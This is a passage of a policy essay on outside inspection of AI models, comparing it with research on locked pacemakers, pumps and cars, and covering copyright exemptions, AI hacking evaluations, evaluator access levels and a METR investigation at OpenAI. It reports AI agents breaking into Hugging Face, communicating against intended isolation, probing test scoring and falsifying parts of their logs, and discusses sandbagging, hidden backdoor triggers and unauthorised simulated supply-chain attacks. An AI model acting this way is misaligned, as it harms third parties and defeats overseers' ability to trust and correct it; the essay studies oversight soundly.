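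The U.S. Copyright Office says it will consider the exemption as if it were new, but it has not rejected it. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last on 22 March 2027. The existing exemption stays in force until October 2027. The office intends to recommend renewing all the others, including the one for security research.

### Why AI researchers did not get an exemption

In the 2024 round, several groups asked for similar protection for research on AI. The first petitioner, Weiss, wanted to study bias in generative AI models. A group of academic researchers, the Hacking Policy Council (which represents security companies) and others wanted broader protection for research on "trustworthiness" in general, including discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful answers. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains why they thought the existing exemption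 was not enough. The exemption protects research on security flaws, but a model that treats job applicants unfairly may not have a security flaw.

NTIA supported a new exemption modelled on the existing one for security research, but it doubted that section 1201 applied to several of the barriers researchers had described. If the Copyright Office agreed, NTIA asked it to say so clearly, because the uncertainty was discouraging important research. If the office would not recommend a new exemption, NTIA wanted it to read the existing one as covering at least some of this work.

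Opponents included film, music and video-game companies and the bodies that license the digital locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared a broad exemption would cover films and games, and argued that Congress and regulators should decide how to govern AI. One of their lawyers told the hearing that the office could not protect researchers from the consequences of breaking a service's terms.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed with that last point. She narrowed the request to generative AI services that companies run on their own servers, since the researchers had given no examples of section 1201 obstructing work on other systems. She found that their research would probably count as fair use, a lawful use of copyrighted material without permission. But the law required them to show that section 1201 was the obstacle to their research, and in her view they had not.

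She gave two reasons. One was that the harm came from the companies' control of access to their services, which an exemption from copyright law would not change. The researchers' own evidence supported her. They had said the risk of losing an account could be enough to deter people, and they cited a paper that acknowledged that legal protection alone would not stop companies from suspending accounts.

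Her other reason was that the researchers were probably not violating section 1201. Most trial courts that have considered the question have held that logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user then breaks the terms of service. The U.S. Copyright Office also concluded that a limit on how fast someone may send requests does not count as controlling access to a copyrighted work under the law.

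On the evidence she had, the decision seems right about hosted services. The 2015 exemption was useful because a researcher could buy a car or an old implant and needed only the law's permission to examine it. Nobody can buy a copy of a hosted model, so the same permission would not give a researcher access to it. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security. That could matter more as makers put AI into products that people own. A researcher could lawfully examine a car's software for a flaw that lets in a thief, but might need a new exemption to find out whether it recognises some pedestrians less reliably than others.

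The October 2026 notice groups the new requests into ten classes. The ones Gayed names cover captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. None is for research on AI trustworthiness, though his list is incomplete. He quotes the office's view that an existing exemption for text and data mining lets academics bypass locks to compile training data for AI models, which is different from inspecting a model in use. New petitions were due in August 2026. If nobody requested an AI research exemption by then, one could take effect no earlier than October 2030 under the usual timetable.

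## Where AI systems differ from locked devices

Outsiders learned most of what they know about closed pacemakers, pumps and cars by buying the equipment and taking it apart. They can't do that with a hosted AI model, so a copyright exemption would have helped AI researchers very little. AI also differs from firmware in how developers repair it, who suffers when people misuse it, and whether anyone can undo a release. AI tools have also made flaws easier to find in all kinds of software, including that in older devices.

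### Buying a pump and asking for a model

For their study of four pacemaker manufacturers, Rios and Butts bought the equipment on eBay without asking the companies. But outsiders who want to study a hosted model need its developer's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models from many companies. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes closed models as accessible only through interfaces their developers control.

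Even governments run into this limit. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which says they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their overall rating of its hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their ratings of other models.

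A cooperative developer can also switch off a model's safeguards for testers, a kind of access that researchers never got from possessing a device. The two institutes tested American closed models this way, which only the developers could arrange. A researcher with an ordinary account would have tested the model and its filters together, and could not have told which was responsible for a poor score.

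A hosted model is much harder for outsiders to inspect than encrypted firmware, since an attacker would have to steal the weights to examine them. But most attackers don't need the weights, because they want the model's help and can ask for it with an account. Keeping the weights private therefore obstructs research on the model's internal workings much more than it obstructs misuse of the service.

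Hosting a model also leaves researchers with no alternative if the developer refuses to cooperate. When Hospira would not check its other pumps, Rios bought some and checked them himself. Researchers can't buy a hosted model and inspect it themselves, so the developer's rules on access matter more for AI than they did for pumps.

### Quick repairs and partial ones

A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once. It can add a filter, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model, and nobody has to visit a clinic or a dealer. A hosted model resembles the carmakers' servers in this respect. The best argument against publishing flaws in implants is that patches reach patients slowly, and that hardly applies to a hosted model.

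A repair that takes hours, however, probably changes only the filters around the model, not the model itself. If a pacemaker accepts commands from strangers, it lacks a check on who sent them, and an engineer can write one and test it. A model's behaviour comes from training and depends on very many weights (nearly 3 trillion in Kimi K3), so there is often no single faulty line to correct. The developer can train the model further and measure whether an unwanted behaviour has become rarer, but showing that it has gone is much harder.

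For example, three months after K3, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the share of false claims on the company's own stress test fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. That is a large improvement, but about one claim in 12 was still false, and a pacemaker update that still let in one unauthorised command in 12 would not count as a repair.

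A new version can also be worse than the old one in some respects. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is one test of one kind of behaviour, and there is little public evidence on how long unwanted behaviours persist from version to version.

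Repairs to conventional software can also be partial, as they may have been for Texas Instruments' immobiliser. But an engineer who has the code can usually trace a fault to its cause, which is seldom possible with learned behaviour.

This makes coordinated disclosure harder to apply, because the practice relies on a patch, after which publication does little harm. If training only makes a behaviour rarer, there is no obvious date on which the details become safe to publish. Researchers could reasonably wait longer to publish the exact inputs that produce a dangerous answer than they would to publish a flaw in a website. They would have much less reason to hide that the problem exists, since users need to know about it and the description alone is of little use to an attacker.

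### Harm to people who never used the model

A flaw in a pump or pacemaker mainly endangers the patient who depends on it. Cars can also harm people who don't own them, as pollution from Volkswagen's diesels did. With AI, users themselves may misuse the model and harm people who have never heard of it.

Computer crime provides the clearest examples. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes an attacker who took more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar credentials from over 400 organisations, including Harvard University. A public database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. There were 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The AI assisted a human attacker in 197 of the 289 and ran the attack by itself in 25. The compilers warn that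 they can count only the attacks people noticed and wrote up. Some of the increase may therefore come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

The economic argument for outside inspection is stronger when a product harms third parties. An injured patient can sue the maker of a pump, and hospitals can switch suppliers. An organisation whose passwords were stolen with a model's help may not be a customer of the developer, and it may never learn which model the thief used. The database does not identify a model for 170 of its 289 attacks. Developers can therefore expect to pay for only a small part of such harm, so they have less reason to look for it.

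Inspecting an AI model can reveal its abilities as well as its defects. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model that can do this may be working as its developer intended. In that case there is no defect to patch, and the developer has to decide who may use the ability and under what safeguards.

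Publishing what a model can do is usually less dangerous than publishing a flaw. If AISI announces that a model can break into a company's network, criminals learn that such a model would be useful to them, but they still have to get one that will follow their instructions. The announcement also lets defenders know that they need to prepare.

Testing a powerful AI model with its safeguards off is riskier than testing a pump on a bench, because the tester has a working tool for attacking other people. This is a good reason to vet testers and secure the computers they use. The risk has no real equivalent in the device record and is probably the strongest new argument for restricting the deepest forms of access. It doesn't justify excluding all outsiders, because without independent tests the public has only the developer's word for what the model can do.

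### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to a device with published code. Outsiders can study their internal computations, and the provider can't change or withdraw the copy they are using, so another team can repeat an experiment on the same model a year later. AISI says some safety research, including some of its own, needs this access.

AISI could run two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, through other companies, so it did not need the developers' own services to test them. It found that the models' safeguards hardly interfered with its tests, and that their hacking ability matched that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

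The institutes learned similar things about hosted models, because testers need only a model's replies to measure what it can do. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. Weights matter most for understanding why a model behaves as it does, but a developer that cooperates fully can give testers most of what they need to find out how dangerous it is.

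The misuse that followed each kind of release is harder to compare. The developer of a hosted model can look through its records and recognise an attack, as Google does for Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. But nobody has such records for a model running on a criminal's own computer. Detection bias makes a locked pump look safer than an inspectable one, but it probably makes hosted AI models look worse, because their developers can see more of what users do.

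Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. Copies spread beyond the developer's reach, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The AI hacking tool ARTEX illustrates how little a takedown achieves. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 of the tool's control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after it was taken down from GitHub. The researchers counted internet addresses, so one person may account for several. ARTEX is a tool built around AI, not a model, but copies of weights can spread in the same way.

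Neither firmware nor an AI model can be recalled once it is published, but publishing firmware is much less dangerous. Downloading an insulin pump's code shows a person how the pump works, and the maker can still replace the pumps if they have a serious flaw. Someone who downloads a capable model, however, has the capability itself, and the developer can't remove it with a later fix.

Moonshot tried to reduce this risk before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored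 85.7%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model was still far more capable than the one it replaced, probably because general programming skill helps with hacking even without special training. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, so some users may be able to restore part of what Moonshot removed. But the model scored below DeepSeek's, which suggests that Moonshot met its narrower aim of not releasing a better hacking model than those already freely available.

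The device record gives good reason to let people inspect AI systems, but it can't justify publishing the weights of every model. Carmakers never had to give each researcher a permanent copy of something that could attack strangers in order to let them inspect a car. AI developers can also let outsiders examine a model without releasing its weights, which seems the better choice for the most capable models. Withholding a dangerous model's weights may mostly delay the danger, however. If open models continue to follow closed ones by four to seven months, defenders will have less than a year to prepare.

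### What an AI attacker can do to a locked system

Defenders have to prepare for AI that is much better at breaking into other people's systems than it was at the start of 2026. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder simulation of a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

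| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI and a specialist company had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. These experts knew the system as well as any maker knows its product, but the models still found unintended routes. That counts against carmakers' 2015 claim that competent insiders make outside testing unnecessary.

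The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal with an ordinary account would face the safeguards, and a well-run company might notice an intruder during those 15 hours.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another evaluation, which tested whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

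### Does AI lower λ?

These results show that searching for flaws has become easier, but that does not necessarily lower the search-difficulty factor, λ, which is a ratio. If AI makes flaws 50 times quicker to find in both locked and inspectable systems, λ does not change. It falls only if AI speeds up the search more in locked systems than in inspectable ones.

There is some evidence that AI might narrow the gap between examining closed firmware and examining source code. Closed firmware is slow to examine because it has to be reverse engineered, and Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 finished one such task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long. But AI also reads ordinary source code quickly. XBOW, a company that tests systems by attacking them, found that Mythos Preview was strong at analysing source code, though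 it also saw limits, according to The Decoder. This suggests that having the source still helps and that λ remains above 1. To measure this directly, researchers could give the same model the same program with and without its source code and compare how long it takes to find the flaws.

A lower λ would weaken the case for locks. In the earlier example based on Anderson's theorem, the lock did harm once it deterred 16% of outside testing with a λ of 5, but that threshold drops to 4% with a λ of 2.

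More inside testing could offset this. The gain from locking is proportional to λ − 1, so the same fall in λ cuts it to a quarter, and the maker would need four times as much inside testing to restore it. AI makes that feasible, as it did for the firms in Mosk's study. AISI has also used AI models to find configuration errors in its own cloud systems, which it could then correct. A maker with excellent AI tools might therefore still gain from a lock, particularly if outsiders can't get the same tools. If they can, each outsider the lock deters is a bigger loss.

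AI's effect on timing is more certain. To use invented figures, suppose testers have searched a product until an attacker would need 10,000 hours to find a flaw, and then a new tool makes everyone's searches 50 times faster. The attacker now needs only 200 hours. The maker can restore the old level of safety by searching for another 9,800 hours with the same tool, or about four days with 100 copies running at once. But its engineers still have to write and test the patches, and customers have to install them. Until the patches are installed, the product is much easier to attack than before, whether or not anyone can read its code.

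That period might last a few weeks for a website. It would have lasted months for the Abbott pacemakers, and for the old Medtronic insulin pumps it would not have ended until patients replaced them. Easy searches for flaws are therefore most dangerous for the products that are slowest to repair, many of which are locked.

### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026, the PHP Foundation released urgent patches for two critical flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language that many websites use. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) counts both flaws among those that AI discovered. In *PHP2Shell explained*, Kerner (2026) describes a worldwide rush to patch systems.

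The flaws had survived for years in code that anyone could read, affecting versions as far back as 5.4, released in 2012. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, adds that a small team of maintainers had known about the problem for two years. Volunteers can leave a reported flaw unrepaired, as Medtronic and GM did.

Word of the flaws also leaked before the patches were ready, and an agreed delay protects users only while the flaws stay secret. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a security company's decoy servers recorded the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix.

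The damage seems to have been smaller than many people feared. OffSeq's decoys recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours, and they could not show whether any attack on a real website succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* conflicts with Ferreira's headline, which described the attack as ravaging servers. By December, Irei was asking whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to say, because rapid patching may have prevented the attacks that people had feared.

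Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw reopened the same line of attack in November, despite the patches.

Open projects are particularly exposed during this period because they often repair code in public before the repaired version reaches users. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues such as these repairs into working attacks, so secrecy agreements protect users less than they used to. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, notes that unreleased repairs used to be very hard to spot and are now very easy to find. Attackers are already automating exploitation too. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google found an AI system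 exploiting already patched flaws without human input.

This gives closed products a modest advantage, since their makers can prepare a repair privately. They lose much of that advantage when they release the patch, because attackers can study the patch too. Madhavapeddy proposes faster patching and release, which would help both closed and open products.

### Whether projects closed their code

Finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of the work for many open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, but somebody still had to repair each flaw. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, reports that Anthropic began offering open-source projects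 free AI checks in October. These help projects that have time to act on the results, but an overworked volunteer may just get a longer list of flaws to fix.

Some projects have responded by limiting what outsiders can send them. Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that curl, a widely used data transfer program, stopped paying for reports of flaws, and that GitHub now lets projects restrict who may propose changes. Outsiders can still inspect these projects because the code remains public, but a researcher who finds a flaw may have more trouble getting anyone to look at it.

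Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, announced in April 2026 that it was closing its code after five years as open source. Its co-founder wrote that AI can systematically scan public code, and that openness increasingly gives attackers "the blueprints to the vault" (Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*). The company left a separate version public for hobbyists.

The theorem gives this decision some support, because locking helps most when outsiders have already tested the code thoroughly, as they may have done over five years. But It's FOSS notes that the code Cal.com ran already differed from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. Outsiders had less chance to test those parts, where a flaw would probably do the most harm.

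Cal.com also has an advantage over makers of pumps and pacemakers because it can run its current code on its own servers, where attackers can't get a copy to analyse. A pump maker that closes its code still sells that code inside every pump, and AI is making the code easier to extract.

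## What outsiders can inspect in deployed AI today

Outsiders can inspect a hosted AI model only as far as its developer allows. Most people get an ordinary account, while some evaluators get a version of the model without its safeguards. In the summer of 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying records of what its models had done. Each kind of access can reveal some kinds of flaws but will probably miss others.

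### What each kind of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how much of a model evaluators can examine, how much the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It places grey-box access, which lets evaluators see or change some of the model's internal workings, between black-box and white-box access. The table uses the paper's access levels and adds a row for company records and staff.

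| Access | What outsiders can do | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Send requests to the released product | Bad answers and weak safeguards that users also meet | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Black-box access for evaluators | Test versions without safeguards and read the model's reasoning | Dangerous abilities, before release | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
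| Grey-box access | See how likely each answer was, and train the model further | Rare answers, and abilities the model normally withholds | Behaviour that shows only in a full view of the computations |
| White-box access | Examine and change all the internal computations | Behaviour that no test question brings out | What the model did in actual use |
| Records and staff | Read training records and logs, and question employees | What the model did and what the company knew | Anything that nobody recorded or disclosed |

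An ordinary account is a poor tool for finding dangerous abilities. Safeguards may block the requests that would reveal them, and usage limits may leave too few results to support a conclusion. Evaluators with fuller black-box access can switch off the filters and read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can help them tell whether the model was unable to do a task or declined to.

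Black-box tests easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in every 100,000 tries (an invented figure). An evaluator who sends the request 10,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, but a service that receives the request a million times a day will give the answer about ten times daily. Evaluators with grey-box access may be able to see the probability of each possible next word. If they know which answer to look for, they can then calculate its probability from a single request.

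Hidden triggers are harder to find. Somebody could train a model to behave well unless a request contains a secret string of ten random letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so an evaluator who tried a million a day would need nearly 390,000 years to try them all. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to make such triggers easier to detect. They think evaluators with only black-box access would struggle to find them even if the company handed over all its training data.

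Models may also have abilities that they don't normally show. Training may have taught a model to refuse certain requests, or the model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators with grey-box access can train the model further on their own examples and see whether the ability appears. White-box access lets them look for signs of the ability in the model's internal computations.

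Evaluators can get some idea of what a model may have learned from a company's training records, but not of how well it can use that knowledge. An evaluator who saw only Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, from which Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks, might have badly underestimated its hacking ability. Logs show what a model did, including behavior that no tester would have thought to provoke, but evaluators need the model itself to find out what it would do in a new situation. Employees who are willing to talk can explain how the company compiled the logs and who noticed a problem.

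### Whether deeper access finds more

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. According to Charnock and colleagues, Casper's team found black-box methods unreliable for detecting hidden triggers and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. Casper is also one of the 2026 paper's five authors, so its agreement with the earlier paper is not independent support.

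Experiments on open-weight models have since strengthened the argument. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 work by Che and others in which tests that interfered with a model's internal computations could uncover dangerous abilities that question-and-answer tests missed. They also cite research suggesting that examining those computations may help expose sandbagging. But as far as they knew in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Nobody outside the companies could therefore say how much the usual tests missed in the most capable models, and a short list of known problems was weak evidence of safety, as it was for infusion pumps.

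They argue that more access reduces the number of dangers evaluators miss. It can also reduce false alarms, since evaluators with more time and information can repeat a surprising test and check whether they misunderstood the result. Both effects are plausible, and the experiments on open models support the first. The size of that effect for closed models is unknown.

The evidence from medical devices and cars suggests that deeper access is most useful once somebody knows what to look for, as researchers did when they examined Volkswagen's firmware after the road tests. Even then, access may not be enough to show whether a system is safe. NASA's engineers had Toyota's source code and still could not prove that its system was safe, and a model's weights are much harder to understand than source code.

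### What access costs the developer

Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access puts a company's secrets at risk. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities of its answers. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack, and leaked details of how to defeat the safeguards could help criminals.

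The paper describes leaks as unlikely and suggests precautions that other industries already use. Evaluators can work at the company's offices or through a controlled connection that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Their accounts can expire automatically, the company can record everything they open, and they can sign confidentiality agreements. More advanced methods would let evaluators run tests without seeing the company's secrets, but these are still inefficient for very large models.

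Staff time may be harder to save. Employees have to set up these precautions and supervise the evaluators, and the people who know how may be busy. A long evaluation can also delay a release. If the developer keeps working on the model in the meantime, evaluators may test a version that differs considerably from the one the public gets. Standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the work but not the delay.

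The paper concludes that the benefits might outweigh these costs, partly because companies often invite outside assessments that no law requires. These invitations are good evidence that companies find limited access worthwhile, but much weaker evidence about white-box access, which companies had not been offering.

### Who has which access now

The public can use closed models through ordinary accounts and can download open ones. A university laboratory with enough computers can therefore examine the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro more closely than any outside evaluator appeared to have examined a closed model by January 2026. People who study closed models through their own accounts must follow the terms of service or risk losing the account, and the US refusal of a copyright exemption in 2024 did not change that.

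Evaluators who work by agreement with a developer usually get black-box access before release, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. They often have very little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. Evaluators may also have to take a company's word for its results instead of seeing them. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.

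Some evaluators have had grey-box access. For example, OpenAI let outsiders train one of its models on their own data in 2023. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had given evaluators more than 20 working days or detailed information about its training data.

Government institutes have had the deepest access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their protective filters, with details of their design and known weaknesses. Developers have also turned safeguards off for the institutes, as OpenAI did for the hacking tests that AISI reported in December 2026. This access depends on each developer's cooperation, and AISI had no more time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Apollo did.

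### Europe's undefined standard

Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a quarter of that minimum.

The Code is vaguer about access. Depending on the case, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to levels of access:

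- Black-box access with basic information is best practice and the minimum. It might suit a small update to an existing model.
- Grey-box access with more detailed information is the state of the art. It might suit a new model that is much more capable than the last.
- White-box access with full information is the more innovative standard. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

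Even the lowest level of access gives evaluators more than a customer gets. The paper interprets the Code as requiring that evaluators be able to test the versions with the fewest safeguards and see the model's reasoning. According to the paper, companies could also provide the middle level today. But it acknowledges that the Code can be read differently and that its account of companies' current practice relies only on what they have made public. A company that wanted to offer less could argue that its arrangement was appropriate, and the Code's wording would make that hard to disprove.

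### America's unpublished framework

In the United States, the public can't read the terms. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. It also told them to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. Within a few weeks, Reddy writes, the government had used this system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a policy advocacy group, calls the framework voluntary in name only.

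The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments, which matters for AISI because it relies on American developers for much of its access. AISI's December report on OpenAI's models shows that some sharing has continued, but does not give the conditions.

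Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain the administration's AI testing framework. The administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one of them is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The legal grounds for withholding it include exemptions for classified information and internal deliberations.

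Some secrecy about tests is reasonable, because developers who knew exactly what a hacking test contained could train a model to get whatever score suited them. But this is a much weaker reason to hide which models the test applies to or what a developer has to provide. The FDA also sees documents about medical devices that the public doesn't, but anyone can read the law on what makers must submit.

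### Six days at OpenAI

Until 2026, the public had little evidence of what outsiders could learn from an AI company's logs and staff. In July of that year, during hacking tests at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

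METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It could publicly describe the scope and main conditions, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' unedited reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

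Within those terms, METR had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents with their full reasoning. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. However, it could not test the main model, a research model, because OpenAI had shut it down and, by its own account, closed it to its own researchers too. METR therefore lacked even black-box access to that model, which Charnock and colleagues include in their lowest level of access, although it had records of a kind they include only in their highest.

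METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that one or two agents had previously been thought to be involved.

METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's report, still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, although OpenAI agrees that beliefs about the scoring kept many agents going. The difference matters for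 repairs because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that were trying to understand the scoring. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement, as they couldn't settle the one over Toyota's code, because the full records remain private.

OpenAI chose which records METR saw, so METR needed to check that the selection was not misleading. OpenAI first provided about 285 agent records, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out that these were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. It concluded that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Tracing a random sample is a good way to test a company's selection without seeing all of its records.

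The logs also had weaknesses. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined. It found no large-scale tampering but could not rule it out, since successful tampering might leave no trace. Investigators therefore have to consider whether an AI agent under investigation has altered the evidence. A pacemaker's log may be incomplete, but the device does not deliberately falsify it.

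### What METR could not check

Time was the most obvious limit. Reading the messages and files alone, at one minute each, would have taken about 1,170 hours, or 146 eight-hour days. METR's three investigators had at most 18 working days between them, and they left much of the reading to AI. By comparison, Michael Barr's team had about 18 months with Toyota's code.

For most of that work they used GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart, and that it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any. The central figures are probably sound, because METR checked them in several ways. METR's descriptions of individual agents deserve more caution, because people did not always read the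 underlying records closely enough to verify them.

The agreement also left out the important questions of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. The question about a pattern was a natural one, because METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Of the seven questions METR could investigate, six resembled ones it had proposed and OpenAI added the seventh. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

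METR looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July. It did not investigate earlier problems during training or the agents' later break-in to part of OpenAI's own systems. It also did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the claims in the company's report were true. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything after both reports came out.

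METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. It says this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who needs an invitation is in a much weaker position than Billy Rios, who did not need Hospira's permission to publish what he found because he had bought the pumps himself.

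### What OpenAI already knew

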